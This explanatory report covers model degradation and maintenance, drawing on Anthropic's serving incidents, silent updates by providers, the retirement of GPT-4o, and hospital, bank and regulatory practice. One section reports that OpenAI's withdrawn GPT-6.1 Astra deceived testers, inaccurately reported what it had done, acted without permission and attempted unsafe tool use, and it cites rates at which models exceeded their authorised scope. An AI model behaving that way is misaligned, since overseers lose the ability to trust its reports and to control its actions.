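An attempted repair exposed the token-selection fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the sampling software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The cause was that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For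 certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Three faults were also producing different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

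Changes to the servers caused all three faults, and delay made the routing error much worse. If engineers had traced the early complaints to the router before 29 August, the load change could not have raised the share of misrouted requests twentyfold. But the error affected fewer than one request in a hundred at first, so a reasonable operator could have missed it. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where a routing error would show up.

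The token fault also supports acting on weak evidence when a change is easy to roll back. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. They were slower with Opus 3: they had rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but the incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), did not add Opus 3 until 12 September. After finding a fault in shared software, an operator should check every model that runs on it.

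### Changes to the product around the model

In the 2026 case, Anthropic could rule out the weights quickly because the same models gave normal results through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use to call them. The decline affected Claude Code and two related products, so the cause had to lie in the software Anthropic had built around the models.

One change was deliberate. Claude Code lets users choose how long the model thinks before it answers, and more thinking generally gives better answers. In March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic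 restored the higher default after 34 days.

Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. The weights stayed the same, and a message in the program explained the new default, but users who kept it got slightly weaker answers by design. The company had misjudged how users would weigh quality against speed. It could have learned this sooner by offering the new default to a small group first.

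A programming error caused the loss of earlier reasoning. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued its task with no record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the error. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

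The instruction to be brief was released with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction immediately.

In each of these cases, the update caused the initial damage. The loss of reasoning lasted longer because it was slow to diagnose. Anthropic knew the cause of the problem with the thinking default but took a month to decide to reverse it. A system prompt change can need as much testing as new weights. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

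InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by one customer, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a program. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. The symptoms she reported closely matched the faults that Anthropic later described, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims. A change in the work that people gave Claude Code could also have produced part of the pattern.

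### Keeping the incumbent because the candidate was worse

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

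Nothing in these reports suggests that the deployed model, GPT-6 Astra, had got worse. It had come out only on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a large improvement on one of the same weaknesses. In a test using difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% when tested without its usual safeguards. These are the company's own figures, but they explain why a decline would have stood out.

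Keeping the existing model delayed whatever the new one did better. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October release would have been. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding work with fewer tokens, so users did wait for something of value, but they had a capable model in the meantime.

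OpenAI's decision not to release the model fits its promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let behaviour problems block a launch. The warning was also clearer in September 2026, when the scores were bad, than in April 2025, when the scores were good and a few testers were uneasy. Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model.

### What a customer can hold fixed

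A business that builds on someone else's language model can't repair or retrain the original. It can usually choose between a snapshot, one fixed version with its own identifier, and an alias, a name that the provider can point at newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in 19 months. A customer that tested its prompts in the first month and never changed its code would have ended up running them on a quite different model.

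A snapshot avoids this, but it keeps only the model unchanged, so choosing a fixed version of Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from the routing error. Using a second supplier might have protected them. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer with an account at either had a fallback.

The customer can also run its own tests for regressions. Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort complaints and keeps 200 old ones as a test. If the model sorts each correctly 90% of the time, about 20 will fail in any run, with a standard error of about four. A run with 24 failures is therefore little evidence of a regression. Thirty failures would be reason to repeat the test and, if the result holds, to call the provider. Comparing single answers from one day to the next would constantly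 produce false alarms.

Such a test can catch a bad new version but will probably miss a rare server fault. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, on average one or two of the bank's 200 requests would have been misrouted. In the worst hour, about 32 would have been.

Providers eventually retire model snapshots, and customers then have to move whether or not the replacement suits them, so they should run both versions on the same tests while both are available. Retirement dates can differ between suppliers of the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was 338 days.

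Moving to another supplier gives a customer more time but can change the service. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can affect its answers. Abraham and Bucknall found only one host, Together AI, that disclosed the precision for each model. A customer should repeat its tests after changing host, even if the model's name is the same.

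### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to the weights, the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing. To measure how well outsiders could follow such changes, they scored nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models from others. The scorecard for the nine has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety tests. One researcher scored all the answers using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where no company met a criterion, they searched for counterexamples.

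The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can fix on | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
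| Says which dated snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Change logs cover new models and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four of the nine companies document these behaviour changes (the paper gives both figures).

OpenAI published a detailed safety report on GPT-5, covering systems it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a snapshot dated 7 August 2025. The report doesn't link that snapshot to either system, so a customer can't tell whether the published results describe the model it is paying for.

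The scorecard measures disclosure and doesn't count silent updates. A company may score low but rarely change its models, or score high and still make changes that nobody outside notices. The results also depend on a single scorer and on documents that companies revise often. Still, the results show that a customer who sees a decline usually can't tell from public records whether anything has changed.

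Some contracts also discourage outside checks. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses against building competing products. Cohere's terms, for example, prohibit use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". A cautious lawyer might read this as covering a bank's tests of its own complaint sorter, or at least their publication, even though the bank is hardly a competitor.

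Better disclosure is technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash, a code calculated from the model's contents, so a changed model gets a different code. Customers must still trust the host to run the model the code identifies. Abraham and Bucknall also propose that providers log every change to a system prompt, filter or router, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a set limit, and repeat their safety tests after a large change in capability or refusals.

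A log would have helped users who noticed a decline in Claude Code on 16 April, because they could have seen that the prompt changed that day. It would have helped less with the routing error, since Anthropic knew about its load change of 29 August and still didn't immediately connect it with the rise in complaints.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can hurt people even when the replacement does better on tests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had built routines around the old model and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

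For these people, nothing got worse until the company took the model away. A provider that looks only at average scores will miss this loss, because the tests don't measure familiarity or tone. Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. With 500 million weekly users, one in a thousand is 500,000.

OpenAI may have been right to retire GPT-4o despite the objections. The company had listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of the flattering update, and the people most attached to a model may be the most upset to lose it and also the most exposed to its faults. Keeping an old model running also takes servers and staff. A provider can reduce the harm of retiring a model by announcing the date well ahead and offering both versions for some months, so that people can move their work and report what the new model does worse.

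## Who decides and what the law requires

Staff at S&P recommended a wider public warning than the firm gave, and some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o. Both groups noticed trouble early, but other people made the final decisions. An operator that wants to act on such warnings has to settle beforehand who decides, on what evidence and by when. Some legal rules require a company to correct a failing model, while others make changing one slower and more expensive.

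### Why warnings go unanswered

Evidence on why organisations ignore warnings about their models is thin, and much of it comes from hospitals. The best-documented obstacle is the vendor's licence. Davis, Walsh and Matheny argue that a hospital has a right and a duty to monitor any model it uses, whoever built it, but the licence may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain the model. Even with permission, staff can do little if the vendor hasn't explained how it trained the model. Some owners, such as the American College of Surgeons, which updates its surgical risk models twice a year, update their models themselves. This reduces the need for local changes but doesn't remove it.

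Many hospitals also have not agreed on how much worse a model must get before they act. Davis, Walsh and Matheny say the guidance hospitals still need includes clinically acceptable ranges of performance. Even for the suicide-risk model at their own medical center, they could say only that the extra screening might still be feasible.

Engineers can also get too many alarms. Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), and some said they got so many false alarms about their data that they had stopped paying attention to the alarms.

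Lack of money and staff is another documented cause. Frank Raiter gave it as one reason S&P never used its newer mortgage models. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that small hospitals may have neither the data scientists to maintain a model nor enough patients to tell a decline from chance. They suggest such hospitals could share the work through health information exchanges, the networks that pass patient records between institutions. Companies may often fund a model's launch and neglect its upkeep, but we can't tell from S&P's history how common this is.

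There is less evidence that models fail because nobody is responsible for them. One team may build a model, another run its servers and a third use its predictions, and each may assume another is monitoring it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for the performance of each of its AI agents. Banks would do well to consider the question, but it isn't evidence that they can't answer it.

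Fear of blame is also a plausible but unproven reason for managers to avoid updating a model. A bad release can be traced to a date and to the person who approved it, while a slow decline usually can't. Psychologists have found a similar bias in individuals. In experiments that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, many people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could kill, even when it would prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody has shown that managers treat models the same way, but they would have reason to. If each of the invented bank's updates has a 12% chance of being faulty, a manager who approves six has a 54% chance of approving at least one faulty update. If tests reduce the risk per update to 4%, that chance falls to about 22%. A manager who approves no updates avoids the risk, but the bank loses $1,000 a day.

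### Four approaches to maintenance

Davis, Embí and Matheny divide the maintenance of clinical models into four approaches and argue that a hospital needs all four because each misses problems that another can catch.

| Approach | What people do | Main weakness | Who may lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Build a model from stable relations, or one that keeps learning from new data | No design withstands every change, and a model that keeps learning can learn something wrong | Data scientists, with clinicians |
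| Preemptive | Track planned changes to software, codes and guidelines, and adapt models before they happen | It takes continual expert attention, and many changes come without notice | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff |
| Responsive | Monitor inputs and performance, and update when they change | It may prompt updates too small to matter to patients, or have to wait for enough new data | Data scientists, with clinicians |
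| Reactive | Investigate users' complaints, then repair or disable the model | Patients may already be at risk, and users may stop trusting the model | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff |

The earlier cases show why one approach is not enough. The Boston hospital's 2015 switch to new diagnosis codes was planned, so the codes could have been translated preemptively, but the pandemic came without such notice. At Michigan, the pause was a reaction to nurses' complaints, though software could have detected the problem by counting alerts.

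Davis, Embí and Matheny would use complaints only as a last resort, because busy clinicians have to notice the bad predictions first. But complaints can reveal problems that a performance monitor can't, such as an accurate alert that appears after the doctor has decided. Davis, Embí and Matheny propose the four approaches without new data, and no trial has shown that hospitals using all of them do better.

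Jean Feng and colleagues proposed in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (npj Digital Medicine, 2022) that hospitals create "AI-QI" units responsible for the quality of the algorithms in use. Hospital quality-improvement staff already track infection rates or waiting times on control charts, which separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. Feng and colleagues explain how to adapt such tools to a model that stays fixed, but they found methods for continual updating much less developed.

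A central unit would receive every alarm, but it would need strict priorities because checking many models regularly produces false alarms, even when the models work well. The unit also needs authority over the models it monitors, which Michigan's AI committee seems to have had when it paused the sepsis alerts.

### Owners, limits and deadlines

The simplest way to solve the ownership problem is to name one person who must respond to every alarm, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner needs a maintenance budget from the day of launch, or people will argue about money when the first warning comes.

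Somebody outside the owner's team should be able to challenge the decisions. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to do it objectively, and enough standing to get it changed. S&P's committee had the expertise but was not independent enough, because it included people from the group that rated new bonds.

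Someone who is on duty when a model fails should have the authority to stop it. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, under this framework, a human reviewer may need the information, time and authority to pause or halt an action. A reviewer who approves hundreds of actions an hour may not have time to use that authority.

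If junior staff at the bank stopped a sound model, the mistake would be minor. An eight-hour night on the fallback rules would cost about $670 in extra fraud, even compared with the model at its best. A hospital whose fallback is much weaker than its model may want a second person to confirm a stop, provided that person can be reached.

Limits and responses should also be set before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, a manager who has promised a sales figure can find a reason to accept a drop in the model's performance. The limits will sometimes be wrong, so the policy should allow exceptions, but someone other than the model's owner should approve them in writing.

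Every alarm also needs a deadline for deciding whether to keep waiting, because monitoring a model becomes neglect if nobody revisits that decision. The deadline should be shorter when losses are growing faster.

The record should include any decision to wait, along with the estimated harm per day, the reason for waiting, the evidence the owner expects and the date the decision lapses. The Federal Reserve notes that documentation helps banks track recommendations, responses and exceptions. After a few years, the bank could also use these records to check whether its decisions to wait had usually been wise.

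A lawyer might reasonably object that such a record proves the operator knew about the harm. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that when care involving AI falls below the accepted standard, liability may extend from the clinician to the developer and the hospital. But even without the record, emails and monitoring logs would probably show that the operator knew, without giving the reasons that might justify the delay.

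### A policy for the fraud model

The table is a one-page policy for the invented bank, which sees about 350 frauds a week and normally catches 80% of them. All catch rates are for frauds confirmed after the 30-day delay.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of payments fraud, with a named deputy and $80,000 a year for maintenance, enough for four retrainings |
| Weekly figures | Catch rate and honest payments stopped, for all customers and for each group |
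| Warning | Catch rate below 76% in one week: engineers check the data feed within two working days |
| Decision | Below 72% in one week, or below 76% in two weeks running: within five working days the owner chooses to repair, recalibrate, retrain, roll back, restrict, withdraw or wait |
| Group limit | A group's catch rate more than five points below its level at launch, over at least 350 of its frauds: same deadline |
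| Immediate stop | The model stops more than 5% of payments in an hour, or its catch rate is below 60% for a week: the engineer on call switches to the fallback rules without asking anyone |
| Waiting | The owner records the harm, the reason and the evidence expected; the decision lapses after 14 days, and only the chief risk officer can renew it |
| Release | A new model passes the release checks; the owner can't waive a failed check alone |
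| Restart | The suspended model catches at least 65% of a week's frauds in a shadow run, and the owner and chief risk officer both agree |
| Practice | Staff run the fallback for an hour every quarter and review all limits every year |

Even if the model is sound, chance will produce a warning about once or twice a year, and staff will spend a day or two checking the data feed. The rule for a decision is stricter because a decision can lead to a $20,000 retraining. The limit for an immediate stop is about five times the share of payments that the model usually stops. That usual share is 1% if the model stops 40 frauds and 60 honest payments a day.

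Suppose the catch rate drops to 70% on 1 March. The bank doesn't have a full week of confirmed outcomes until 7 April. If that week's catch rate is also 70%, the owner must decide by 14 April. The bank has lost about $44,000 by then. The week allowed for the decision accounts for $7,000 of this and the label delay for most of the rest, so confirming frauds faster would help more than deciding faster.

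The policy reacts slowly to small declines. A model stuck at 77% would lose the bank $300 a day, and it would take about 14 weeks on average to have two consecutive weeks below 76%. The bank could add a limit on the four-week average, which varies less by chance.

### When an update needs permission

Rules can make waiting cheaper for a company than updating. Suppose the bank had to ask a regulator to approve each new model, and knew that the current model's decline would last 90 days. Without the approval step, retraining costs $46,000 and waiting costs $90,000. Each day of review adds $800 to the cost of retraining, because the old model keeps running. If the review takes 55 days, the bank saves nothing by updating. If the application also costs $20,000, the saving disappears after 30 days.

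Even without such a rule, a company may prefer to wait if other people bear the losses, as they did at S&P. If customers pay for three-quarters of the fraud, waiting costs the bank $22,500 and retraining $26,500, even though retraining would save the bank and its customers $44,000 together. A legal duty to correct the model can change that calculation. Such a duty guards against neglect, while review before release guards against bad updates, and a regulator that imposes only one pushes companies towards the mistake the other would help prevent.

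In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews only some software changes to medical devices. For a device cleared by the common 510(k) route, the manufacturer must file a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the device's intended use changes in a major way. Retraining a diagnostic model can meet that test. Hospitals then keep using the old model while the manufacturer prepares its evidence and the FDA reviews it.

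Congress created a way round this in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the planned changes. For a sepsis model, this could be retraining once a year on new adult patients, with the same inputs and the same purpose.
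- A modification protocol. This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against limits set in advance, release it and inform users.
- An impact assessment. This compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks, including risks from several changes together.

If the retrained sepsis model fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the new version. Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan, so the ordinary rules would apply.

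The law doesn't require manufacturers to seek a plan. If a manufacturer has one, the exemption covers only changes that follow it. The guidance on the three parts is a set of recommendations, and the FDA can accept a different approach that meets the law.

In February 2020, before Congress wrote the practice into law, the FDA authorised a heart-ultrasound program with a plan for future updates. The program helps users capture usable images, and the FDA cites it in its January 2021 action plan on AI software. The case is evidence that a company can get such a plan through review. Showing that patients then spend less time with an outdated model would require comparing update times and outcomes with and without plans.

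Even with a plan, a model may not get the update it needs. The plan permits the manufacturer to make updates but doesn't require them, and it covers only the changes somebody foresaw. A hospital that wants to recalibrate the model locally still depends on the vendor unless the plan and the licence both allow it.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to act but also limits changes to a system. Its strictest rules apply to systems classed as high-risk. The provider of such a system is the organisation that develops it or puts its name on it, and the deployer is the one that uses it professionally. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

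A provider must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life (Article 72). If the provider has reason to think the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate (Article 20). It must also tell the deployers it has supplied. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

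Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create such a danger, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay (Article 26). A hospital that sees a serious risk therefore cannot legally wait for the vendor to respond. The article sets no numerical limit, so someone at the hospital has to judge whether, for example, a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.78 is a danger.

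These duties will be binding but do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and life insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so companies can't count on further delay if technical standards arrive late. Under the amending law, providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

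The Act's high-risk rules would cover the invented bank's credit-scoring model but probably not its fraud model, because the entry on creditworthiness explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

Retraining may count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified and documented at the start, much as the FDA's plans do. An ordinary refit on newer data doesn't automatically count as a substantial modification, but the provider has to be able to explain why it doesn't.

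The same definition matters to a hospital that adjusts a vendor's model, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk (Article 25). A hospital whose licence allows retraining could therefore still decide that the legal burden is too heavy. Correcting the overall level of the predictions is less likely to count as a substantial modification than refitting the model with new inputs for a new group of patients.

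The transition rules add a reason to leave old systems alone. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a lender puts a credit model into service in November 2027 and its predictions worsen in 2029. A thorough redesign could bring the lender under the new duties, but leaving the model alone would not. The lender may therefore be tempted to make a series of small corrections when it needs a new model. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

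### Guidance for American banks

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the current guidance on banks' models, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies say that when a model's performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected, banks generally consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. A bank may also use an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output. The agencies also suggest that banks prepare procedures for problems before and after a model's approval, and that they monitor vendors' models as well as their own.

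The agencies set no deadline or minimum level of performance, and they let each bank choose its own limits. The guidance is voluntary, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that scores only 10,000 payments a day is probably smaller than that.

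*Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Patomak, reports that the new text dropped the 2011 version's term "model owner", its expectation of an annual review and its explicit duties for a bank's board. The new text still recommends clear responsibilities, but a bank that wants a named owner and a fixed date for review now has to write both into its own policy.

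The definition of a model excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, so the guidance would not cover the bank's fallback rules. The bank should still test those rules, because they take over when the model fails.

Generative AI and AI agents are outside the guidance too. The OCC's framework of November 2026 covers them, but it is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. According to the National Law Review, the framework covers kill switches, tested fallbacks and notice of vendors' changes, among other matters. It also addresses systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, which a check for outages would miss. A bank generally remains accountable when a vendor supplies the AI, even if that vendor built its product on another company's model. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that routine examinations included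 questions about vendors and kill switches even before the framework appeared. A bank can't be penalized merely for departing from the framework, but it may have to explain a gap to an examiner, such as a payment agent that nobody can switch off.

### NIST's provision on deactivation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any kind. Under provision Manage 2.4, an organisation should have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibility for doing so and ensure that the people responsible understand their role. Provision Govern 1.7 covers retiring systems safely. The framework is voluntary and sets no threshold for switching a system off.

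| Rule or guidance | Status | What it means for a failing model |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Binding law, but a manufacturer chooses whether to seek a plan; the guidance on their contents is voluntary | Allows specified updates without a new submission each time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Requires monitoring, correction and, where there is a serious risk, suspension |
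| US bank guidance of April 2026 | Voluntary | Recommends considering adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Voluntary; a resource for examiners | Directs attention to stop authority, fallbacks and vendors' changes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommends a working way to deactivate a system and a person responsible for it |

A customer can make voluntary provisions binding by writing them into a contract. A hospital buying a sepsis model could require notice of every change, a correction within 30 days of a confirmed decline, and the right to recalibrate the model locally and to stop paying while it is off. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs.
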